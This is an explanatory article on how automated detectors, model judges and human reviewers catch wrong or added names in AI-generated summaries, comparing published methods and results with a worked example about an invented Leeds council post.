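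For people's names, *Bias in News Summarization* takes a sensible middle course by requiring the surname to match and any other word to be the right first name or a title. "Councillor Shah" would pass this test, while "Nigel Goldsmith" and "Zac Goldwin" would fail. The researchers could apply it because they had put the names into the articles themselves and knew every first name. An ordinary article may refer only to "Mr Juncker", in which case the rule can't confirm that "Jean-Claude" is right. The rule also doesn't help with organisations, so it doesn't solve the Leeds United problem.

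Expanding abbreviations removes some false alarms but can hide a real error, because finding an abbreviation in the source does not confirm what it stands for. One story that Argese and colleagues examined expanded "FM", which stood for foundation models, to "flash memory". A more elaborate detector that combined name matching with a search for similar sentences missed the mistake.

All of this depends on the recogniser finding the names. Katwe and colleagues warn that general-purpose recognisers may misread gene names, chemical formulas and legal citations. If the recogniser misses a name in the summary, the program won't search the source for it, so an added name can go undetected.

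### Entity linking

Entity linking partly solves the problem of variant names. A linker looks up each name in a knowledge base, a database of people, places and organisations and the facts that connect them. It chooses the entry that best fits the context and replaces the name with that entry's identification number. The detector can then compare numbers instead of spellings.

In Wikidata, a public knowledge base, the number for the United States is Q30. *Faithful to the Document or to the World?* (Dong, Wieting and Verga, 2022) lists 18 ways to write that name, from "U.S.A." to "'Merica". If the linker works, "Leeds City Council" and "Leeds Council" get the same number and Leeds United gets a different one.

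The connections between entries can also help separate true additions from false ones. Dong and colleagues found that 59.9% of the place names in XSum's human-written summaries were missing from the article, but 31.6% of those missing names were directly linked in Wikidata to something the article mentioned. One article described a fire in Wimblington, and a model's summary put the fire in Oxfordshire. Wikidata places Wimblington in Cambridgeshire, so a program could use that link to detect the error. It could also use Wikidata to confirm that "West Yorkshire" is a correct addition to the Leeds summary.

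Following more links brought little benefit. The articles and Wikidata together covered 59.8% of the place names in the summaries after one step and 60.2% after two. But the second step increased the average number of facts per article from 790 to 5,365, and each extra fact is another chance for a wrong name to look supported. For example, Wikidata connects Leeds United to the city it plays in, so a detector that accepted any connected name might let the club's name through again.

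Linkers also make mistakes. In *Entity Commonsense Representation for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2018), a linker matched "Wednesday" to "Wednesday Night Baseball", and 26.9% of the links in a random sample were incorrect. That was an older system, but *ELEVANT* (2022), a tool for diagnosing linkers, still has a category for cases where the linker chose the most popular candidate over a rarer correct one, which is much like the summariser's mistake. In "Leeds delays bus-lane scheme", such a linker might attach "Leeds" to the football club and flag a correct summary.

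Little-known people are harder to link. A local councillor probably has no entry in the knowledge base, so the linker either finds nothing or picks a better-known person with a similar name. For names like Amina Shah and Joan Pell, the program has to go back to comparing spellings.

The idea has some support in medicine, which has more complete lists of terms. Katwe and colleagues scored two summaries of a medical text, a good one that used everyday synonyms such as "heart attack" and a bad one that invented conditions. Their name score compares a summary's names with both the source and a reference summary, and higher is better. With plain matching, the bad summary scored higher, 0.298 against 0.272. After the researchers replaced each term with its number in a medical database, the good summary scored higher, 0.470 against 0.345. But this example was hand-picked, and across 50 medical articles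 the scores rose by an average of only 0.007.

### Comparing a name's probability with and without the source

Matching treats every name missing from the source alike, so it can't tell West Yorkshire from Arsenal. Cao and colleagues tried to distinguish such names by how likely a model is to restore the blanked-out name without the source (the prior) and with it (the posterior).

Suppose the name e consists of the tokens e₁, e₂ and so on, c is the rest of the summary, and s is the source. The prior probability is

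prior(e) = P(e₁ | c) × P(e₂ | c, e₁) × …

and the posterior probability is

posterior(e) = P(e₁ | c, s) × P(e₂ | c, s, e₁) × …

For the prior, Cao and colleagues used a BART model that had only been pre-trained, partly by filling in blanks. For the posterior, they fine-tuned another model on news articles and human summaries, with one name removed from each summary. Both models use the words on either side of the blank, whereas the summariser had only the words to the left when it wrote the name.

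With invented numbers, the calculation for "Leeds United" in front of "delays bus-lane scheme after Amina Shah objects" might go as follows. Without the post, "Leeds" has a probability of 0.02 and "United" a probability of 0.30 after it, so the prior is 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006. With the post, "Leeds" rises to 0.95 but "United" falls to 0.03, and the posterior is 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.029. The other names from the Leeds summaries could look like this:

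| Name in the summary | Prior | Posterior | Whole name in the post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds City Council | 0.002 | 0.903 | yes |
| Leeds United | 0.006 | 0.029 | no |
| Arsenal | 0.001 | 0.0005 | no |
| West Yorkshire (after "Leeds City Council in") | 0.735 | 0.792 | no |

The post makes the council far more likely but barely changes the probability of either club. West Yorkshire is likely even without the post, because the rest of the summary mentions Leeds and the model has learned where Leeds is. A high posterior for a name missing from the source is therefore a hint that the name is true.

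Cao and colleagues turned such numbers into decisions with two nearest-neighbour classifiers, one for whether the source supports a name and one for whether the name is true. They set aside 30% of their hand-labelled names, dates and numbers for testing. Each labelled item becomes a point with three coordinates: its prior, its posterior, and a 1 or 0 for whether it appears in the article. For a new name, the program finds the 30 closest points and gives it the label most of them have. If 25 of Arsenal's 30 neighbours were false names, the program would label Arsenal false.

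The table compares this classifier with simpler methods on the same test. The bottom row, calculated from the full set of labels, gives the accuracy a program would get by approving everything.

| Method | Accuracy: does the source support it? | Accuracy: is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the name in the article? | 92.9% | 81.3% |
| The same, but also accepting synonyms | 90.8% | 81.3% |
| Flag names that are not in the article and have a prior above their posterior | 74.2% | 84.5% |
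| Nearest-neighbour classifier | 92.9% | 91.0% |
| Approve every name | about 69% | about 85% |

The elaborate classifier was no better at finding unsupported names than looking for the name in the article. (An earlier version of the paper put the classifier slightly ahead, at 93.1%.) The two methods also had the same F1 score, a measure that here gives equal weight to supported and unsupported names, so the classifier probably relied in nearly every case on whether the name appeared in the article. When the researchers removed that input, the F1 score fell from 91.7 to 74.8. Removing either probability instead lowered the score by less than one point. Accepting synonyms made the result slightly worse, which suggests that the added names the looser rule let through outnumbered the false alarms it prevented.

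The probabilities were useful for judging whether a name was true. Simple matching has to treat every unsupported name as false, and since about half of them were true, it did worse than a program that approved everything. The classifier's 91.0% is a real improvement, but that improvement is better measured against 85% than against 81.3%.

The classifier was also much less reliable for false names, which matter most. In an appendix to the earlier version, Cao and colleagues sorted the items as supported, unsupported but true, or unsupported and false. The classifier found only 56% of the false items, and 71% of those it labelled false were false. A newsroom that relied on it would miss more than four in ten false additions in similar text.

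How well the model identified true additions also depended on its training data. Cao and colleagues trained a second version of the posterior model on CNN/DailyMail articles instead of XSum, and it gave a very low posterior to many true additions that the first version had given a high one. Names with the largest gap between the two posteriors appeared an average of 2.19 times in the ten most similar XSum training examples, against 0.77 times in the ten most similar CNN/DailyMail ones. Training on XSum had led the model to fill in missing names, which helped it identify correct additions here. Its training data would contain few of the facts needed to check summaries of a council's minutes or a company's internal reports.

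A check for truth can approve an error that plain matching would catch. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, replaced names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with wrong ones and asked models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, to summarise or rephrase the result. Sometimes the model put the original name back. In their illustration, a student describes Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period, and the model's summary describes him as Chinese. The correction is true but misreports what the student wrote. The researchers could find such cases easily because they knew both names and could look for each in the output. Larger models did this more often, so a detector that excuses true additions could overlook more errors as models grow.

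### Names in the wrong role

None of the matching methods can catch a misplaced name. "Amina Shah delays bus-lane scheme after Leeds City Council objects" passes the loose rule, the strict rule and entity linking. Nan and colleagues left such errors to later work because the tools for extracting who did what were not accurate enough.

Cao and colleagues removed the 55 items that misrepresented the article before they ran their tests. If matching had the same accuracy on all the remaining items and missed all 55, its overall accuracy would fall from 92.9% to about 91%. The drop is this small only because BART's XSum summaries contained so few errors of this kind. Most of the hallucinated statements in Ravichander's sample from newer models misrepresented the source. Not all of those statements involved names, but a program that checks only whether names are present would probably miss most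 of the errors in summaries like these.

A model's probabilities might in principle help find the added name. Given the post, a model should assign "Amina Shah" a low probability before "delays bus-lane scheme", because in the post, the council delays the scheme. Cao's experiment can't show whether this works, since the relevant cases were no longer in the data.

Katwe and colleagues devised a relation score that partly fills the gap by comparing subject-verb-object triples from the source and the summary. In one example, a summary credited Johns Hopkins University with a Mayo Clinic study. Its name score was only 0.28, while its relation score was 0.82 and its number score was 0.95. Editors can use these separate scores to see what kind of mistake to look for, although the triples miss more complicated statements.

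### What detectors use in 2025 and 2026

Name matching is still used, mostly as one part of a larger score. Katwe and colleagues introduced their name score in 2025 and made it a third of CHI in 2026. The name score uses spaCy, a standard recogniser, with exact matching and a step that expands abbreviations such as WHO.

The name score matched human ratings of overall quality better than ratings of consistency with the source. The researchers compared it with human ratings of 1,600 summaries from 16 systems. When they averaged each system's scores, the correlation with overall quality, which included coherence and relevance, was 0.58 for the name score and 0.41 for MiniCheck, a program that checks whole sentences against the source. For consistency with the source alone, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.35. On individual summaries, they were 0.058 and 0.380. Because the name score also depends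 on the reference summary, these figures are not a pure test of matching names to the source. Still, a score so weakly related to human judgements of single summaries is a poor basis for deciding which ones to publish.

Argese and colleagues viewed matching more favourably. They used spaCy to extract only people and organisations, because invented authors and institutions were the most common errors in their stories. Of the methods they tried, this was the most stable from one paper to the next, and it did not penalise metaphors. But they considered it shallow because it could not detect false scientific claims, and they gave it only 10% of the weight in their overall score. They compared the methods by reading a selection of stories and did not include error rates.

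Current detectors still use probabilities, but often differently from Cao's method. Many companies can reach a model only through an interface that returns its text and sometimes the probabilities of the tokens it chose. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that use this information and never check the source. The tests used GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and a Llama model.

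One group of these detectors measures whether a model keeps giving the same answer. The software requests ten responses to the same prompt, groups them by meaning and calculates the semantic entropy

SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of responses in group i. If six summaries of the Leeds post name the council and four name the football club, the result is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.67, a sign that something is wrong. If all ten name the club, there is one group, its share is 1 and the entropy is 0. The detector then gives the same score as it would for ten correct summaries.

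Another group uses token probabilities. Pawar and colleagues' TopK score adds how evenly the model spread its probability over the leading candidates for each token to how much its average confidence varied among the ten responses. This can detect doubt even when all the responses agree. But when every response had the same meaning, 21% to 56% of the wrong ones, depending on the dataset, scored lower than a typical correct response.

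The most relevant test, by Pawar and colleagues, used 171 summaries of invented financial texts filled with similar names and figures to provoke mix-ups. In 99% of the hallucinated cases, all ten responses fell into one group, so semantic entropy could not flag them. The researchers measured how often a detector scored a hallucinated summary higher than a correct one, where 0.5 is chance. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy scored 0.492 and TopK 0.560. A variant that measures finer differences between responses reached 0.750, but only 0.468 with GPT-4.1-mini. The test covered invented details, wrong numbers and other errors as well as names, and another model supplied the labels, so it does not give a detection rate for added names. The results do suggest that a model confusing similar names can give consistent responses and so appear confident.

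The weighted average used earlier for the Leeds post shows why. When the post has a strong influence, "United" is an unlikely word, and a detector could notice that the model chose an unlikely word. When that influence is weak enough, "United" becomes the most likely word. An error that comes from a strong association is therefore harder to detect this way than one that comes from an unlucky draw. Comparing the summary with the source avoids this problem, because "Leeds United" is missing from the post no matter how likely the model was to write it.

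Limited access to token probabilities is a further obstacle. Pawar and colleagues requested the five most probable candidates for each token, but the interface for GPT-5.4 returned only the token the model had chosen, so they could not compute the first half of the TopK score. A user checking "Leeds United" could see how probable "United" was, but not whether "City" was almost as probable.

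## What do entailment checkers, question answering and model judges add?

A search for names can find "Arsenal" in a summary of the invented Leeds post, but it can't detect that "Amina Shah delays bus-lane scheme" attributes the delay to the wrong party. To catch that error, a program has to compare the meaning of the summary with that of the source. Entailment checkers, question-answering checkers and model judges all attempt this. Researchers turned to them partly because the usual scores for summaries barely change when a name is wrong.

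### Why word-overlap scores miss a wrong name

The best-known of those scores is ROUGE, which counts the words that a model's summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L looks for the longest run of words that both texts have in the same order. For ROUGE-1, the usual formula is

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the summary + words in the reference).

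Suppose the reference for the Leeds post is "Leeds City Council delays bus-lane scheme after Amina Shah objects", which has ten words if "bus-lane" counts as one.

| Summary | Shared words | ROUGE-1 | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds United delays bus-lane scheme after Amina Shah objects | 8 | 0.84 | no |
| Arsenal delays bus-lane scheme after Amina Shah objects | 7 | 0.78 | no |
| City council postpones plan for bus lanes | 2 | 0.24 | yes |

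Both football clubs score more than three times as high as the faithful paraphrase, because a wrong name changes only a word or two.

The same problem occurs in real summaries. One summary called the London mayoral candidate Zac Goldsmith "Nigel Goldsmith" and scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1. Another called him "Zac Goldwin" and scored 42.4. Both scores are higher than the best system's average of 38.4 over all 500 articles in the study by Maynez and colleagues.

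BERTScore, a later measure, compares words by meaning, so "postpones" counts as similar to "delays". But a summary also scores higher just for staying on the subject. In an example from *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020), the source sentence is about the black poplar, a rare British tree. A summary about Northern Ireland's trees and a list by the "Welsh Architecture Trust" got a similarity of 83%.

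Maynez and colleagues measured how closely several automatic scores followed their annotators' labels. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Score | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.431 | 0.264 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.162 | 0.095 |
| Question answering | 0.044 | 0.027 |

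Entailment was clearly the best of these, though 0.431 is only a moderate correlation. Question answering did worse than ROUGE, which surprised the researchers.

### Entailment checkers

An entailment checker is a classifier that reads two texts and gives a probability to each of three labels: the first text entails the second, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Maynez and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of single sentences and then gave it whole articles, which they admit was not ideal. Later checkers such as SummaC avoid the mismatch by comparing sentences, according to Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*

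A checker of this kind could handle the Leeds post as follows:

1. Split the post into its two sentences and the summary into separate statements, such as "Leeds United delays bus-lane scheme" and "Amina Shah objects".
2. Calculate the probability that each sentence of the post entails each statement.
3. Keep the highest probability for each statement.
4. Flag any statement whose highest probability is below a threshold, such as 0.5.

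With invented probabilities, the results might be:

| Statement | Sentence about the vote | Sentence about Shah | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds City Council delays bus-lane scheme | 0.97 | 0.02 | accept |
| Leeds United delays bus-lane scheme | 0.20 | 0.01 | flag |
| Arsenal delays bus-lane scheme | 0.03 | 0.01 | flag |
| Amina Shah delays bus-lane scheme | 0.06 | 0.05 | flag |
| Amina Shah objects | 0.02 | 0.88 | accept |

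The fourth row shows the gain over a name search. Splitting the summary also matters, because a one-line summary that covers both the vote and the objection draws on both sentences of the post. Neither sentence alone entails it, even if every name is right.

Durmus and colleagues warn that, in practice, entailment classifiers can rely on shared words as a shortcut. In one of their examples, the source sentence said staff at a Wrexham hospital were under "considerable pressure". The summary said instead that inspectors had rated a ward "inadequate", but the classifier still gave it an entailment score of 73%. A sentence in which Shah delays the scheme shares most of its words with the post, so it could pass for the same reason.

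Entailment also can't separate true additions from false ones. The post neither supports nor contradicts a mention of West Yorkshire or a claim about what Joan Pell did, so both count as neutral. The checker in the 2020 study labelled 47.2% of the journalists' summaries neutral, a higher share than for any model's summaries. A summariser could also get an excellent entailment score by copying the first sentence of every article, so the score is useful only alongside some measure of content.

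### Question-answering checkers

A question-answering checker turns the summary into questions and tests whether the source gives the same answers. In the version by Durmus and colleagues, software hides one name or noun phrase at a time in a summary sentence. A language model writes a question whose answer is the hidden phrase, and a second model answers it from the source alone. The score is the average word overlap between each hidden phrase and the second model's answer.

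For the Leeds United summary, hiding the club's name could produce the question "Who delayed the scheme?" The summary's answer is "Leeds United" and the post's is "Leeds City Council". The answers have two and three words and share one, so the overlap is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.4. The question "Who objected?" gets "Amina Shah" from both texts and scores 1, so the average is 0.7. With Arsenal in place of Leeds United, the first question scores 0 and the average is 0.5. The more obvious error scores lower, but the shared word "Leeds" again raises the score for the wrong club.

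This method can also catch misplaced names. A football article said Ross Wallace and Steven Reid might return from injury, but the summary named Dean Marney and Steven Reid. The question "Who and Steven Reid could return for the premier league match?" got "Dean Marney" from the summary and "Ross Wallace" from the article. Durmus and colleagues classed this as a wrong combination of material from the article, so a search of the article for Marney's name would probably have found it and missed the error.

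The method fails if the question contains the wrong name. One summary in the study by Maynez and colleagues said Leeds United came from two goals down to beat Huddersfield Town in the EFL Cup. Annotators had marked part of it as unsupported, but the software generated a question about which team Leeds United had beaten and found the matching answer, Huddersfield Town, in the article. The question assumed that the rest of the sentence was true. Similarly, "What did Leeds United delay?" would get the answer "the bus-lane scheme" from both the invented post and its summary, so the check would miss the wrong name, Leeds United.

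Maynez and colleagues suggest three reasons for their weak result: the question generator was trained on human-written text but used on flawed machine summaries, it copied unsupported material into its questions, and matching answers are poor evidence of faithfulness when the summary reduces a whole article to one sentence. Having so few questions was probably a factor too. The software generated about 1.5 per machine summary, so many names may never have been the answer to a question.

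On the same collection of BBC articles, Durmus and colleagues found the opposite. Their question-answering score had a rank correlation of 0.21 with human labels, while entailment and ROUGE had no significant correlation. The two studies used different models for both methods, and Durmus and colleagues first removed summaries that made no sense. The results don't establish which method is better, but they show that performance depended heavily on the component models. In a hand check of 100 questions, the answering model behaved correctly on 78. It had trouble recognising when the source contained no answer, which can happen when a summary adds a name.

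### Model judges

A general-purpose language model can judge summaries without special training by following written instructions to compare the texts. Atasoy and colleagues gave GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash an article and its summary, and defined a hallucination as information that the article does not support. The judge had to explain its decision, then copy the shortest unsupported phrase or write "none". For the Leeds United summary, a correct response would explain that the post mentions a council but no club, and return "Leeds United". They told the judge to return only the first such phrase, so a summary with three added names would produce one flag.

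Other judges work from a list of error types. Ramnath and colleagues compared a basic instruction to look for contradictions and new information with three longer lists of specific errors in summaries of conversations. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to choose from 11 error types, mark the faulty phrase and write a correction. These models would probably label Joan Pell's objection as "baseless information" and a summary in which Shah delays the scheme as a contradiction of the input.

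Marking a phrase such as "Leeds United" helps an editor more than an overall score of 0.7, because the editor can look for the phrase in the source straight away instead of having to find the problem first.

### How well do current models recognise a wrong name?

Wrong names seem to be among the easier errors to recognise. For *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to put one error into each of a set of correct answers to questions and human-written summaries of conversations. Some errors swapped a name, some changed a relation such as the order of events, and some added a whole unsupported statement. Fourteen models then had to identify the type of error. The table gives the accuracy of five of them in English.

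| Model | Swapped name, answers | Swapped name, summaries | Changed relation, summaries | Added statement, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.1% | 90.1% | 79.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.0% | 88.6% | 77.3% | 65.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 86.9% | 75.1% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.6% | 86.2% | 74.4% | 62.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.5% | 69.8% | 58.4% | 45.1% |

The models tested were roughly 6 to 10 percentage points less accurate at identifying swapped names in summaries than in answers, across the four languages. Abdaljalil and colleagues attribute the gap to the longer, looser text of a summary, where a wrong name stands out less. Hindi was the hardest language, and GPT-4o identified 82.0% of the swapped names in Hindi summaries.

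These figures don't show how often a judge would notice a wrong name in ordinary use. The models were given the correct text next to the altered one, were told that the altered text contained an error, and had only three error types to choose from. A newsroom checking an AI summary has no correct version to compare it with. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because it had written the errors.

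The categories also don't group all added names together. "Arsenal delays bus-lane scheme" swaps one name for another, so it belongs to the easiest type. If a summary of the post included a new statement, such as "Joan Pell called for a public inquiry", the error would belong to the hardest type, even though Pell is also an added name.

Atasoy and colleagues used two older collections of news summaries with human labels. They gave their judges only the article and the summary, which is closer to ordinary use.

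| | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 235 | 1,600 |
| Share labelled as hallucinated | 51.9% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini's agreement with the labels | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with the labels | 87.7% | 86.9% |
| Agreement between the two judges | 91.5% | 94.0% |

The result on QAGS-C is more impressive, because a program that approved every summary in SummEval would agree with 81.6% of the labels, only seven points below GPT-5 Mini. The researchers set both models to reason as little as possible, so the figures may understate the models' abilities.

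*Averaging Bias* (2026) compared model judges' judgments with a human annotator's on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B's judgments differed from the annotator's on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and Llama 3.1 8B's on as many as 29%. A judge with a 10% chance of being wrong on each sentence would make at least one mistake in 41% of five-sentence summaries, if its mistakes were independent.

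All of these studies cover several kinds of error, and the last two don't report names separately. They also used models that are now outdated, so current judges may well do better.

### Are inserted errors easier to find than real ones?

Researchers often test detectors on errors they inserted themselves, so they know exactly where each error is. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gives the practical reasons: real hallucinations are infrequent and unpredictable, differ from model to model, and are expensive to label.

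However, a detector may learn to recognise the insertion. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, points out that inserted errors reflect the procedure that created them, so a detector that catches them may still miss the errors that models make on their own.

HAD illustrates the risk that a model trained on inserted errors can do poorly on natural ones. Xu and colleagues trained their models on about 90,000 examples, with errors inserted by GPT-4o. On their own test, where half of the texts contained an inserted error, the 14-billion-parameter model correctly judged whether a text had an error 89.1% of the time, compared with 63.1% for GPT-4o without the special training. On the naturally occurring errors in FaithBench, their model scored 51.9% on balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on faulty and sound summaries so that guessing gives 50%.

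| Detector | Type | Balanced accuracy on FaithBench |
|---|---|---|
| HAD, version that gives only a yes or no | Trained detector | 57.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Model judge | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | Model judge | 56.3% |
| HHEM-2.1 | Vectara's detector | 55.7% |
| HAD, full version | Trained detector | 51.9% |
| True-NLI | Entailment checker | 50.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Model judge | 44.9% |

The fall from 89% to 52% is not a fair measure of the difference between inserted and real errors, because Bao and colleagues chose summaries that detectors found hard. They picked ones on which five detectors, including GPT-4o and True-NLI, disagreed, and this especially lowered the scores of those five. That can't explain the whole fall, since HAD was not one of the five and still did badly.

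The definition of an error may also have lowered some detectors' scores. FaithBench labels content "benign" if the source doesn't support it but a reader would accept it as true or sensible. The researchers counted summaries with this label as sound when they scored the detectors. A strict checker that flagged West Yorkshire would therefore have lost marks for requiring the source to support every name.

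*DetailVerifyBench* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, using image captions. It asked models to mark the wrong words in long captions, some with real errors and some with inserted ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.64 on inserted errors and 0.10 on real ones, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07. Captions are a different task, but the size of the gap is a reason not to treat 90% on swapped names as a rate for real summaries.

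Inserted errors are still useful for testing and training detectors. In the caption test, the models ranked in nearly the same order on both kinds of error, so an inexpensive artificial test may be enough for choosing between two detectors. Detectors trained on inserted errors can also find real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes a Qwen model trained on errors inserted into reviews of scientific papers. It found all 20 genuine errors that annotators had identified in 1,161 reviews from another conference. The detectors' scores hardly changed when different models inserted the test errors, so the detectors hadn't simply learned one model's style of mistake.

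### When the judge relies on what it already knows

A judge may use knowledge from outside the source and accept an added name because it is correct. Sometimes its instructions allow this. The judge in *HalluScan* (2026) checks each statement against the supplied text "and general knowledge", so it could reasonably approve the addition of West Yorkshire. An organisation that wants only supported names can tell the judge to use the source alone, as Atasoy and colleagues did.

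But a judge may not follow that instruction. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the two answers matched. In some cases they had replaced the correct reference with a wrong one, for example changing the footballer Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann. The judges were still supposed to mark "Lehmann" correct if the reference was "Lehmann".

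GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the reference was altered with a randomly chosen replacement. The judges' most common error was rejecting a candidate that matched the altered reference. Replacing a person with a famous one made the problem worse. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2.

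A judge could flag a name that the source does contain if it conflicts with what the judge learned in training. Suppose a news article names a council's new leader, but the judge learned the old leader's name. The judge may then mark the new name as an error in a faithful summary. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) found this pattern in two smaller models that had to decide whether to accept new facts. Even when given a trusted source and told in the prompt that it was correct, they accepted only 30% and 40% of genuine updates that contradicted what they had learned.

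Some judges are much less prone to it. In tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points of accuracy with either random or plausible replacements. On the science questions, a version of Qwen3-30B with reasoning training fell from 99.0% to 85.2%, while the ordinary version fell from 98.6% to 49.3%. Greater size alone did not help, since the ordinary Qwen3-30B lost more accuracy on one set of questions than a 4-billion-parameter model in the same family. All of these tests used short answers, and the researchers caution that results may differ for summaries.

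*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compared longer texts that models had written from lists of true facts with texts written from altered facts. On a five-point scale for faithfulness, one judge, Kimi, scored the texts based on altered facts 0.05 points lower, and another, DeepSeek, scored them 0.18 points lower. Both effects are small, but because the judges rated the same texts, the difference between the effects must come from the judges.

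The judge and the summariser may also share the same associations. If a strong link between "Leeds" and "United" led one model to write the club's name, a judge with similar training might miss it. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges favoured their own output or that of related models. In the study by Atasoy and colleagues, the two judges agreed with each other more often than with the human labels. Mistakes in the labels were probably part of the reason, because two of the researchers re-examined disputed cases and usually sided with the models when both models agreed. However, the researchers had read the models' explanations first, which may have influenced them.

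The association may matter less for a judge, though, because it only has to check a name already in the summary, not produce the right one. A name search has no associations, so running one alongside the judge would catch Leeds United even if the judge missed it, provided the search requires the whole name. An experiment is still needed to test whether a model overlooks names it added itself more often than names another model added.

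### Why false alarms can outnumber real errors

Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it raises a flag, if the error it looks for is rare. Let p be the share of summaries that contain an added name, h the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of sound summaries that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are right is

p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f).

The table applies this to 10,000 summaries and a detector that catches 90% of added names.

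| Summaries with an added name | Sound summaries flagged by mistake | Real errors caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 1,800 | 800 | 69% |
| 2% | 10% | 180 | 980 | 16% |
| 0.2% | 10% | 18 | 998 | 2% |
| 2% | 1% | 180 | 98 | 65% |

The first three rows use an equally good detector and differ only in how often the error occurs. Benchmarks tend to resemble the first row or be more favorable to the detector. Half of the texts in HAD's own test contained an error, as did about half of the summaries in QAGS-C. A company whose summaries rarely contain added names would see far more false alarms per real error than those tests suggest. If 2% of summaries contain the error, false alarms outnumber the errors caught unless the detector wrongly flags fewer than about 1.8% of sound summaries.

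Combining two checks is one way to reduce false alarms. Suppose a name search and a judge each catch 90% of added names and each wrongly flag 10% of sound summaries. A program could flag a summary only when both checks do. If their mistakes were independent, it would catch 162 of the 200 errors in the second row, 18 fewer than either check alone, and raise 98 false alarms, so 62% of its flags would be right. Real mistakes won't be fully independent, but these two methods do go wrong for different reasons. For example, a search can wrongly flag "British" when the source has "Britain", while a judge should accept it.

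Accepting more false alarms doesn't always reduce missed errors. Pawar and colleagues tried this with detectors based on a model's probabilities and repeated answers. On summaries of financial texts full of similar names, letting the false alarm rate rise from 5% to 15% brought little improvement.

The detector in *HalluPeer* caught all 20 reviews with real errors but wrongly flagged about 252 of the other 1,141 (22.1%). Only about one flag in 14 was right, but someone using the detector would have had to read 272 reviews instead of 1,161 to find every known error.

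## How well do human reviewers catch an added name, and do they agree that it is an error?

When a detector flags a name, someone still has to compare the summary with the source to decide whether the name is an error. Researchers also rely on human labels to score detectors. Reviewers agree fairly well when they check a summary one name at a time, but they can agree and still miss errors. In *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024), three reviewers agreed almost perfectly but missed about four in ten of the faulty summaries. People also disagree about whether an added name is an error if it is factually correct.

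### How a careful review works

For their 2020 count, Maynez and colleagues trained annotators fluent in English and ran two pilot rounds on articles they did not reuse. They told the annotators to ignore how good a summary was and look only for unsupported content. Each annotator marked the unsupported words and classified them as intrinsic or extrinsic. Annotators separately assessed whether each of the 1,869 machine summaries with at least one marked passage was true, and could use Wikipedia and Google to decide.

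Cao and colleagues used the same order for single names. Suppose a summary of the invented Leeds post reads "Leeds City Council in West Yorkshire delays bus-lane scheme after Councillor Joan Pell objects". A reviewer would:

1. Read the post and mark the three names in the summary.
2. Look in the post for each name, or for wording that implies it. Only Leeds City Council is there.
3. Check that the council has the same role in both texts, which it does.
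4. Label West Yorkshire and Joan Pell as unsupported.
5. Look up those two names elsewhere. A map confirms the county, and the minutes of the meeting would show whether Pell had objected.

It makes sense to leave the lookup until last, because a reviewer who knows that Leeds is in West Yorkshire may read past the county without noticing that the post never mentions it.

Finding the right passage can be slow, because current models reword so much that a search for the exact words often fails. Bao and colleagues built their annotators a tool that highlights the source sentences closest in meaning to any words selected in the summary. Annotators had to write a reason for each passage they marked.

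Careful review is also slow. Subbiah and two colleagues needed about ten hours to review 96 summaries of one-page stories, or roughly six minutes per summary. At that pace, if 2% of summaries contained an added name, reviewers would take about five hours to find each one.

### What a reader can notice without the source

Most people who read a summary never open the source. They may notice a name that doesn't fit, such as Arsenal, but they have no reason to question a plausible one, such as Joan Pell or the West Ham match in the police report.

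Leeds United is somewhere in between, because noticing it depends on what the reader knows. Someone who has never heard of the club could take it for a local campaign group. Even reviewers with the source can have this problem. In a pilot by Bao and colleagues, many texts were about European sports, and annotators who didn't know the terminology struggled with them. The researchers removed such texts from their benchmark, so its results don't show how well reviewers cope with an unfamiliar subject.

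### How often reviewers agree

Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 1 if reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

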